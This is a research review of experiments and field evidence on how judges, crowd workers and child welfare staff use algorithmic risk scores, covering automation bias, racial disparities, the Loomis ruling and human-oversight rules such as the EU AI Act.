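The participants were not judges, and it is hard to say whether the gap would be narrower or wider in a courtroom. Judges have more experience, and Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of them believed that a statistical tool could outperform their own predictions of risk, so they might pay less attention to a score. But the gap could also be wider. Race was a single word in the experiment's profiles, whereas a judge sees the defendant's name and face, and other studies have found that judges are harsher toward defendants with darker skin. The sessions also averaged 20 minutes, which is too short to show how people's use of a score changes over months.

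The information was also unrealistic. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that participants in such studies get a short, consistent list of relevant facts, while judges work with police reports, victim statements and other material of uneven value. Some of that material bears on risk but isn't included in the score, whereas participants in the experiment had almost no information that the model lacked. A departure from the score that was a mistake in the experiment could therefore be good judgment in court.

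### An attempt to find the effect again

In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) report that the pattern appeared again in their next experiment, under all six ways of presenting the score and for loan applicants as well as defendants. They concede that Mechanical Turk experiments are "no substitute" for studies of real settings.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) did not find this effect in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They asked 531 Mechanical Turk workers to assess 40 people each, drawn from Pennsylvania sentencing records. For each person, participants estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. In the first 14 cases, they had no score but learned whether each answer was right. In the next 25, they had a score but no feedback. About half of the participants saw the score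 together with the profile, as in Green and Chen's experiment, while the rest answered before seeing the score and could then revise their answer.

This design lets researchers measure the score's influence on each participant by comparing their answers before and after seeing it. Average influence was 0.37, well below Green and Chen's 0.61, and Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between Black and white offenders. They also found no significant difference when they looked only at cases where the score was higher than the participant's own estimate, which is where Green and Chen had found their gap.

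This result is not enough to refute Green and Chen's finding. Fogliato and colleagues set a significance threshold of p < 0.001 in advance and reported only whether each result met it. Green and Chen's influence gap, with a p-value of 0.02, would also have missed that threshold. The two studies also used different risk scores. Fogliato and colleagues included race in their model because versions without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones. The influence gap is best read as uncertain and perhaps small, and a different score, population or procedure may be enough to make it disappear.

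The participants' predictions were uneven by race in other respects too. When shown the risk score, participants wrongly predicted a new arrest for 60.7 percent of Black offenders who were not rearrested and 46.5 percent of white offenders who were not rearrested. Yet they overestimated the risk of white offenders by more. The recorded rearrest rate was 51 percent for Black offenders and 37.1 percent for white offenders, so the human predictions showed the same conflict between fairness measures as in the COMPAS dispute.

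### What crowdsourced studies can miss

Fogliato and colleagues were as interested in the method as in the result, and several of their findings affect how to interpret the 2019 experiment.

Green and Chen asked participants only to estimate the chance of a new arrest, then calculated false positive rates by applying a 50 percent cutoff. Fogliato and colleagues also asked for predictions, and found that participants who put the chance below 50 percent still predicted an arrest 26 percent of the time. Only about a third of participants consistently treated 50 percent as the dividing line. The false positive rate in this study was 40.8 percent when calculated with the cutoff, but 49.2 percent when calculated from participants' own predictions. Green and Chen's 2019 false positive rates could be too low for the same reason.

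People often moved their risk estimates toward the score, but they revised only 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions, and not always toward the model's. A difference of about a point in estimated risk, like the one in Green and Chen's data, might therefore alter very few decisions.

People who saw the score at the start ended up 16.1 points from it on average, while those who committed to an answer before seeing it ended up 13.3 points away. Psychologists would expect the opposite, because people tend to anchor on the first number they encounter, that is, to stay close to it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the score immediately may have wanted to prove that they were not just copying it. The amount of influence a score has in such a study therefore depends partly on when people see it.

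Haste could also explain part of the double counting, since hurried people may lean on whatever stands out in a profile, such as a list of convictions. Fogliato and colleagues' participants spent an average of 15 seconds on each assessment, and half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less. Green and Chen's participants weren't much slower. Their median time for the whole task, including the tutorial and surveys, was 12 minutes, or less than half a minute per defendant. However, Fogliato and colleagues found that their main results held when they removed the fastest answers.

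Their most serious objection is that predicting risk is different from making a decision. In the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68 percent of people convicted of drug felonies and 21 percent of those convicted of drug misdemeanors, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same (47 and 45 percent). The judges were responding to the seriousness of the crime, which barely affected the participants' predictions. A score may therefore change how risky a judge thinks someone is without changing the sentence.

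That objection is weaker against Green and Chen, who studied pretrial release, where punishment is not supposed to play a part. But a bail judge must still decide how much risk justifies detention, and no participant in either experiment had to make that decision.

### Later experiments

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports another pretrial experiment, which compared participants who got no algorithmic advice, always got it, or got it only in selected cases. The algorithm's classifications had the largest racial disparity, even though the defendant's race was shown to participants and was not an input to the algorithm. Participants without advice had among the smallest disparities. Those who always got advice, or got it in cases selected by a learned policy, fell in between, so in this setting people took on part of the disparity in the advice.

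More recent work on advice from language models suggests the same, at least for hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had work histories of similar quality, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations labelled as coming from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves, basing the moderately biased ones on how three real language models ranked résumés.

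For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3 percent of the time when they had no advice. That figure rose to 90.4 percent when the advice recommended only white candidates and fell to 9.3 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates, so the two shifts were nearly equal in size. Even participants who said the recommendations were of poor quality shifted their choices toward them.

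Wilson and colleagues found that people generally followed biased advice whichever group it favored. If they had followed it more readily when it favored white candidates, that would have been a disparate interaction of the kind Green and Chen described. But the task made the advice easy to follow. The qualified candidates were about equally good and participants had to choose unequal numbers from the groups, so the advice could serve as a tiebreaker. Matching the work histories also removed any equivalent of a longer criminal record for people to count twice. The study is good evidence that people adopt the bias in a recommendation, but it can't show whether they add their own bias to a calibrated score.

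Fewer experiments have used actual judges, and none of the recent ones repeats Green and Chen's test. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested judges' treatment of rich and poor defendants, so their experiment, summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, concerned class rather than race.

The largest study of judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), tested a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One received JudgeGPT with training in its use, another received JudgeGPT with only generic training, and the third received only the generic training. A comparison of opinions the judges wrote before and after the intervention found little evidence of systematic change in religious or gender bias in the language. But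 the judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and drafting, and it gave them no risk score to accept or reject. The wording of an opinion is also an indirect measure of how a judge treats the people in the case.

The closest equivalent to Green and Chen's design for judges using risk scores is a randomised trial in a working court. *Man and machine* reports that the trial found no significant effect on error rates for any racial group.

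## Whether a human decision-maker corrects a flawed score

When critics say that a risk score is inaccurate or biased, the organisations behind it often answer that a person makes the final decision. Northpointe advised staff to use their professional judgment to decide when to override COMPAS, and Arnold Ventures stresses that judges do not have to follow the PSA. Green found the same appeal to human discretion in all ten documents he reviewed on American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. If these organisations are right, a flawed score does limited harm because someone will catch its mistakes.

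### What a safeguard has to do

To correct a flawed score, a judge must first notice that it is wrong. Judges also need a sense of how accurate the scores are in general, so that they rely on them neither too much nor too little. And their corrections must not introduce new bias.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (November 2019) sets out three testable criteria that cover these requirements. The accuracy criterion is that people should predict better with the algorithm than without it. The reliability criterion is that they should be able to tell how well they and the algorithm are doing, and adjust their use of it accordingly. The fairness criterion is that their response to the algorithm should not be biased by race, gender or other sensitive traits.

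Someone who copied every risk score without opening the case file could pass the tests of accuracy and fairness. Copying improves accuracy if the score predicts better than people do, and it treats scores the same way for every group. But this person would never catch an error, so the claim that a human is a safeguard depends mainly on reliability, which requires noticing when the score is wrong.

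Automation bias is uncritical reliance on a system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two forms in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot overlooks a fault that the cockpit display did not flag. In a commission error, a person acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it. At a bail hearing, a judge would make an omission error by releasing a dangerous defendant because of a wrongly low score, and a commission error by jailing a harmless one because of a wrongly high score.

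Earlier research links automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and finds less of it when people have to answer to others for their decisions. According to Green, it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In his example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

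Most of this research concerns diagnosis, where the correct answer already exists. Bail decisions involve a forecast, which can be sound even when the outcome is bad. If a score puts ten defendants at a 10 percent risk and one of them is arrested again, the score was accurate for the group, but the judge who released that defendant may still remember the case as the algorithm's mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people rely too little on an algorithm, mostly in forecasting tasks like this.

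### Six ways of presenting a score

Green and Chen tested their criteria in March 2019, again with workers on Mechanical Turk. 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant assessed 40 people from a pool of 300. The loan model used seven facts, including income, credit score and interest rate. The loan records did not include race, so Green and Chen could test fairness only in the pretrial half. They paid participants by the same formula as in the first experiment.

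The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. One group saw no score. Another saw the score as a plain number next to the profile, which is roughly what a judge gets. The remaining four groups each tested a possible improvement:

- The answer form came with the score already filled in, and participants could change it. Some jurisdictions similarly treat the score as the default and require judges to justify departures.
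- Participants gave their own estimate first, then saw the score and answered again. Green and Chen call this condition "Update".
- The score came with an explanation listing the facts that had raised or lowered it noticeably. One purpose was to stop people from counting a criminal record twice, as they had in the first experiment.
- After each answer, participants learned what the person had actually done.

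The table gives the average reward, where 1 is perfect, for the conditions that stood out.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score plus feedback on outcomes | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Showing participants the plain score closed 46 percent of the gap between unaided participants and the model for defendants, and 68 percent for borrowers. When participants made their own estimate first, these figures rose to 60 and 82 percent. The prefilled form and the explanations were also better than no score, but neither was significantly better than the plain score.

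As in the first experiment, participants could have scored fairly well by giving the same answer every time. About 32 percent of the defendants in the pool had a violation, so a participant who always answered "30 percent" would have averaged about 0.781, compared with 0.782 for participants in the best condition. For borrowers, the same constant answer would have earned about 0.806, more than participants earned with the plain risk score.

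Feedback backfired because a person either violates the terms of release or doesn't. After learning the first person's outcome, many participants began to give estimates of 0 or 100 percent. In the pretrial group, 42.9 percent of first answers matched the score, but only 26.4 percent of later ones did. Feedback is often suggested for training users of such tools, and this result is a reason for caution about giving it one case at a time.

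Estimating first seems to have worked partly as training. Before they saw each defendant's score, participants in this condition averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw any scores. About two-thirds of their advantage over that group was already present in their first estimates. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that people who committed to an answer first ended up closer to the score.

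### Reliability and fairness in the experiment

Participants could not tell how well they were doing in any condition. Their confidence was either unrelated to their performance or, in two of the loan conditions, higher among people who did worse. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy either. Green and Chen found that participants relied more on the score when it was more accurate only in the loan task, and only when they saw explanations. In three of the pretrial conditions, participants relied on the score less when it was more accurate.

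These results undermine the idea that people naturally sense when an algorithm is wrong, but the test was very hard to pass. Suppose ten defendants have a score of 30 percent and three of them miss court. In hindsight, the score looks poor for those three and good for the other seven. To rely on it selectively, a participant would have needed information that separated the three from the seven. The profiles offered almost none. Race and gender were the only facts in the defendant profiles that the model had not already used, and the loan profiles had no such facts. Participants outside the feedback group also couldn't check the algorithm's record.

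Judges get more information about each defendant, but they too get little feedback on their decisions.

The most striking improvement in fairness came from asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score. When the score was shown on its own and was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. Asking for an estimate first reduced the gap by 81.5 percent, to 0.07.

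The two figures are not quite comparable, because Green and Chen measured influence from each participant's own initial answer in the estimate-first condition, but from the average answer of people who saw no score in the other conditions. The gap in deviation avoids this problem because it depends only on the final answer and the score. It fell from 2.3 percentage points with the plain score to 0.6, a reduction of 73.9 percent, so the improvement is probably real. The remaining gap had a p-value of 0.053, so it could be due to chance.

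Explanations were partly meant to prevent racial disparities in how people used the scores, but people who saw which facts had raised the score still placed Black defendants above their scores and white defendants below them on average. With explanations or the prefilled form, the racial gap in the score's influence was no longer statistically significant, but the gap in deviation from the score was. Feedback produced the largest deviation gap, at 4.1 points.

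How a court presents a score can therefore matter as much as a modest improvement in the score. Green and Chen calculated that the difference between the best and worst presentations was equivalent to changing the model's accuracy by 3.4 percent for defendants and 4.3 percent for borrowers. An agency that wants better decisions could start by changing the order in which staff see information, which is probably cheaper than building a new model.

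### Child welfare workers and a broken score

The best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, staff have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In its first version, one model predicted whether someone would report the child again, and another predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care. Staff saw the higher of the two scores, from 1 to 20. A foster care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory" screen-in, which only a supervisor could override.

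For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero in place of a count. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. This let them study serious errors in real cases, which no one could ethically introduce on purpose.

Staff took the tool's scores into account. They screened in about 45 percent of reports before and after they began using it, but their choices moved closer to the scores. Among reports that warranted the mandatory flag, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

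Staff also seem to have found real signs of trouble that the displayed score missed. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, staff screened in almost 60 percent of reports, compared with about 30 percent of other reports with scores in that range. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families that staff had screened in, compared with 15 percent of the others.

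Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57 percent of those where the flag was a mistake. They therefore corrected some of these errors, but the wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation more often than the average reported family. At lower scores, staff showed no clear sign of recognising inflated ones. The evidence that people correct flawed scores is therefore weaker for inflated scores, which in bail decisions can put someone in jail. The pattern may differ in court, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on clerical errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, which found that judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and were more willing to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes.

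The error was also unusually easy to catch. The tool used incorrect data, but staff could still see the correct data in the county's records. They had also heard the allegation, and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A judge using the PSA could catch a similar mistake, because the judge sees the answer for each factor and can compare it with the defendant's record. Errors in how a model weights correct data are much harder to spot.

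### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions a county's staff made using a risk tool with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide. That policy would have screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the tool's threshold for "high risk". The screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

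The county then supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found that the main result still held.

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
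| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The last row shows that staff with the tool had almost the same gap as before they saw any scores, though a much smaller one than the tool alone would have produced. They kept the algorithm's disparity out of their decisions but did not use the algorithm to make those decisions much more equal.

The hypothetical policy is also a rather harsh comparison. The researchers chose the threshold of 15 partly because it would have screened in about as many children as staff did, but in the corrected data it would have screened in about 59 percent of the Black and white children, compared with about 47 percent under the staff's decisions. However, the threshold alone does not explain the gap, which would have been 11.7 points if the tool had screened in only children with the mandatory flag and 13.9 points if it had screened in everyone with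 a medium or high score.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since one group of children may need more protection. The accuracy of the decisions would help settle this, but the evidence is unclear. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff, and in the corrected one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. The measure itself is also flawed, because it counts a decision to screen in as correct if the county later removes the child or someone soon reports the family again, and an investigation makes removal more likely. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision.

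Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how staff had limited the disparity. Most did not describe limiting it as a goal. They said they considered the whole report and distrusted the score where they thought it gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services. In one case, a family with many earlier reports and frequent use of mental health services got the maximum score of 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Black families in the county have more past contact with public services on average, so giving it less weight narrows the racial gap even if the caseworker never thinks about race.

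Five caseworkers believed that people report Black families too readily, and they allowed for this when they read a report. One said, "Colorblind assessment also feels like it's ignoring the point." These explanations came at least three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so they are plausible but do not prove what caused the smaller gap.

The office also had a procedure much like Green and Chen's best condition. Caseworkers gathered the facts and wrote a recommendation before they ran the score. A supervisor then reviewed the report and the score and decided, and staff often discussed difficult reports with colleagues. A judge in a bail hearing usually decides alone and may see the score before hearing any argument. Allegheny's results are therefore good evidence that people can correct a flawed score, but weak evidence that judges do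 so in courts without these arrangements.

Scores can also correct errors in human judgment. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the overrepresentation of Black children in investigations of low-risk families. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They add that the workers were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality, so the effect may not appear everywhere.

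### The puzzle in State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the judge's discretion a legal condition for using COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge told him the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the crime, his record and the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

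Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report, and argue that other information showed that the score was wrong. In effect, he could look for the kind of error that Allegheny's staff caught, but not for a mistake in how COMPAS weighted the facts.

Besides banning the use of a score to decide on prison or the severity of a sentence, the court ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within these limits, they may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set the conditions of supervision.

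These rules are hard to follow together, since a judge who keeps someone out of prison because of a low score has used the score to help decide whether that person goes to prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight" and said the sentence would have been the same without it. Green calls this reasoning circular, because scores cannot improve sentences without changing some of them.

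On a more generous reading of the ruling, a score could help a judge choose among several sentences that the judge's other reasons support, without being decisive on its own. But the ban on using scores to set severity rules this out when those sentences differ in length. The ruling makes most sense for conditions of supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring, where a score can change the outcome without breaking any of the court's limits.

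The limits are also hard to enforce. At sentencing, the trial judge named the risk tools as a reason to refuse probation, but at a later hearing said they had made no difference. An appeal court has little evidence of a score's influence except such statements. Green cites evidence that people often do not realise an algorithm has changed how they decide. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment did judge the score's influence on them fairly accurately, but unlike a judge whose sentence is under appeal, they had no reason to play it down.

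The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores include written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that no one had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that it was not developed for sentencing, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. However, the warnings do not specify how much to adjust a score, such as whether a Black defendant's 8 should count as a 7, a 5 or an 8. Judges would have to work that out themselves, a skill that participants in the second experiment lacked.

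### Laws that require human oversight

Wisconsin's approach is common. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies worldwide on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen, including the Wisconsin ruling and Allegheny County's documents, stress that people must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

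Restrictions on fully automated decisions do not affect bail courts, where a judge already makes the decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid them by having an employee approve the results. Policies that ask for meaningful oversight do not define it, but Green finds that they repeatedly call for an overseer who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and does not rely on it too much. Judges can already override a score, but this helps only if they use that power well. Studies of explanations and transparency give little reason to think that understanding the algorithm improves decisions, and automation bias makes overreliance hard to avoid.

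The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains all three elements. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. High-risk systems include certain tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For systems of this kind, the new date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest.

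Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. The article would be stronger if companies and agencies had to show that overseers catch errors. They could test this by inserting known mistakes into practice cases and counting how many the overseers find.

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms easier to adopt and shift the blame when those algorithms fail. With a person in the loop, an agency can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. Green describes a Black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies involved blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. But the department's leaders and suppliers had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account,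 was wrong 96 percent of the time.

### Who should have to prove that oversight works

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and give evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green argues that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without a human check, the agency should improve it or drop it rather than hope that staff will compensate for its errors.

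Allegheny County is a counterexample to Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight. Green mentions that staff there successfully overrode errors, but sets this against a larger body of research in which people do badly. In much of that research, people had little information beyond what the algorithm had, so the results may understate how well experienced staff with a full file would do. This weakens Green's claim more than it weakens his proposal, because an agency with evidence like Allegheny's could use it to make its case.

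The burden of proof is also one-sided. While an agency gathers evidence, judges continue to decide without a score, and nobody asks them to prove that their unaided decisions are accurate or fair. If those decisions are worse than the ones they would make with a score, the delay also harms people. And a court cannot show how its judges would use a score until some of them have used it. The proposal should therefore allow limited trials, with a comparison group and a date for deciding whether to continue.

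Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the officials who adopt an algorithm to pursue a public goal from the employees who make the final decision in each case. If the employees can override freely, the officials have no control over which goals the system serves, a problem that better evidence about errors would not solve. Even when employees may change only a small share of recommendations, officials who ignore those changes can choose the wrong algorithm. Employees also cannot support goals that nobody has explained to them.

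A competent overseer can still work against the policy, and it may be unclear who is right. When Allegheny's caseworkers discounted reports they thought reflected racial bias, they were pursuing a different goal from the outcomes the tool was built to predict. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a strength because it limited a disparity. A bail judge who overrides a release recommendation because he or she personally believes in being tough on crime is using the same freedom.

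## How seeing a score changes the weight given to risk

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court or being arrested again, and still disagree about whether to detain that defendant, because they differ on how much risk justifies jail. In a bail decision, a judge has to estimate the risk and then weigh it against the defendant's liberty and the harm of detention. A risk score is meant to improve the estimate and leave the weighing to the judge. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether scores also change the weighing.

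### Estimating risk and weighing it

Risk scores change people's estimates of risk, including those of practitioners. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing*, an experiment in four Pennsylvania counties, judges, attorneys and probation officers rated the risk of six offenders before and after seeing a statistical score, and their ratings were lower afterward. It is less clear that more accurate estimates lead to better decisions. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) describes earlier research in which accurate judgments only sometimes improved decisions.

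A score may affect how judges weigh risk for several reasons. It quantifies the danger of release, while nothing in the file quantifies the harms of detention, such as a lost job or a weaker defense. Green and Chen cite research in which people, including judges, tried harder to avoid losses when a choice was framed in terms of losses. The law professor Sonja Starr suggested that many judges discount their own predictions because they know how hard prediction is, and may give more weight to a prediction that looks scientific.

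Comparing decisions made with and without a score doesn't show whether the score changed judges' estimates of risk or the level of risk at which they detain. Suppose that 28 out of 100 judges would detain a defendant without a score, and 42 would with one. The score may have raised their estimate of the risk from 30 to 40 percent while their standard for detention stayed the same. Or they may still estimate the risk at 30 percent but apply a stricter standard. If the score is accurate, a better estimate is what the court wanted, but a stricter standard changes bail policy without anyone having decided to change it.

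### Experiments with law students and judges

Starr asked 83 law students to sentence two men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewelry. Robert was a married, college-educated executive who had stolen from his own company's stores. William was an unemployed 21-year-old high school dropout who had grabbed the jewelry from an open display case. All the students read these facts, but 40 also read a score that rated Robert low-risk and William moderate-to-high.

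Among the 43 students who did not see the score, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. Among those who saw it, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. Seeing the score lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, a third of the average sentence of five years. About half of that came from longer sentences for William and half from shorter ones for Robert.

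Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, ran a larger experiment with 340 judges. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the file either included risk information or did not. Palo Alto University's summary gives the results:

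| Probability of incarceration | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same risk information reversed the gap. Skeem and colleagues think this happened because poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Seeing the score may have led judges to treat poverty as a warning sign rather than a partial excuse. The researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor. That would be a change in how judges estimated risk, not in how much weight they gave it. Green and Chen point out that neither this experiment nor Starr's can separate the two.

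The size of the reversal also calls for some caution, since only about 85 judges read each version and the researchers had tentatively expected risk information to affect rich and poor defendants alike. They deliberately wrote a case that could go either way, and they warn that the effect would probably be weaker in a real courtroom.

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked 309 people who worked on juvenile cases, mostly probation officers, for both an estimate of risk and a decision, so that the two steps could be studied separately. Participants read about a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, whom a risk tool had labeled low, moderate, high or very high risk. The label had no significant direct relationship with their decisions to place the youth outside his home. But a higher label led to a higher estimate of the chance of reoffending, and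 people with higher estimates were more likely to choose placement. The youth's race made no significant difference to these relationships.

These results suggest that people act on their own perception of risk rather than on the label itself. Everyone in the experiment saw a label, so the results can't show whether seeing one changes the weight people give to that perception. Asking people for an estimate may also make them think harder about risk when they decide.

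### Separate groups for predicting and deciding

To avoid that problem, Green and Chen had some people predict and others decide. In May 2020, 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers completed the experiment, 1,040 in a pretrial setting and 1,100 in one where the government lends money for home improvements. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. In both groups, a quarter of participants each estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest each made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people. The score was a percentage with no recommendation, and a tutorial explained what mattered besides risk.

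The researchers still needed a figure for perceived risk for each decision. They used the average estimate from participants who had made predictions about the same defendant, about 18 people per average. They matched decisions made with the score to predictions made with it, and did the same for decisions and predictions made without it. If the score affects only the estimates, defendants with the same perceived risk should have the same chance of detention whether or not participants saw the score.

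A logistic regression tested this. With R as perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so that 30 percent is 3, the results for bail were

log-odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60 × R

log-odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87 × R

The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. Each 10-point rise in perceived risk multiplied these odds by 1.82 (e to the power 0.60) without the score and by 2.39 with it. The table shows the effect for individual defendants.

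| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% |

At the same perceived risk, participants who saw the score were more lenient toward a defendant than those who did not see it when that risk was below about 42 percent, and harsher when it was above.

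### The effect on the racial gap

Seeing the score made predictions more accurate and lowered average perceived risk from 40.6 to 38.9 percent. The detention rate fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent overall, from 38.7 to 35.9 percent for white defendants, and from 47.7 to 45.5 percent for Black defendants. Green and Chen report that the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. Calculated from their rates for each group, the increase is smaller, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, and Green and Chen do not explain the difference.

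A steeper curve widens the racial gap in detention because participants perceived Black defendants as riskier on average. Among participants who saw the score, average perceived risk was 40.7 percent for Black defendants and 35.7 percent for white defendants. Two defendants with those perceived risks have chances of detention about 7 percentage points apart on the flatter curve and about 10 points apart on the steeper one, even if people apply the same curve to both races.

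To estimate how much of the gap came from the decision step, Green and Chen ran a simulation with 4,375 other defendants. They fitted models of how participants predicted risk and made decisions, with and without the score. They then combined the predictions of people who saw the score with the decision rule of people who did not. No participant behaved this way, but it is what supporters of risk scores expect, that the score will improve estimates of risk without changing the weight people give it. This combination produced a racial gap of 5.6 points. When the simulation instead used the decision rule of people who saw the score, the gap was 7.5 points. Green and Chen attribute the 1.9-point difference to the change in weighing.

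The 1.9 points reflect more than the steeper response to perceived risk, because the simulation's decision models also let the score change how people responded directly to a defendant's race, age, charge and record. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is also not very informative, because it depends on how many times the researchers ran the simulation (1,000) and ignores uncertainty in the fitted models.

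### Loans

The score affected loan decisions differently. It cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent and made predictions much more accurate, yet the rejection rate rose only from 22.1 to 23.1 percent. At the same perceived risk, people who saw the score were much more likely to reject an applicant. At 30 percent, for example, the chance of rejection was 18.8 percent with the score and 8.7 percent without it. The slope of the curve relating perceived risk to the chance of rejection hardly changed, so participants who saw the score seemed more cautious at every level of risk.

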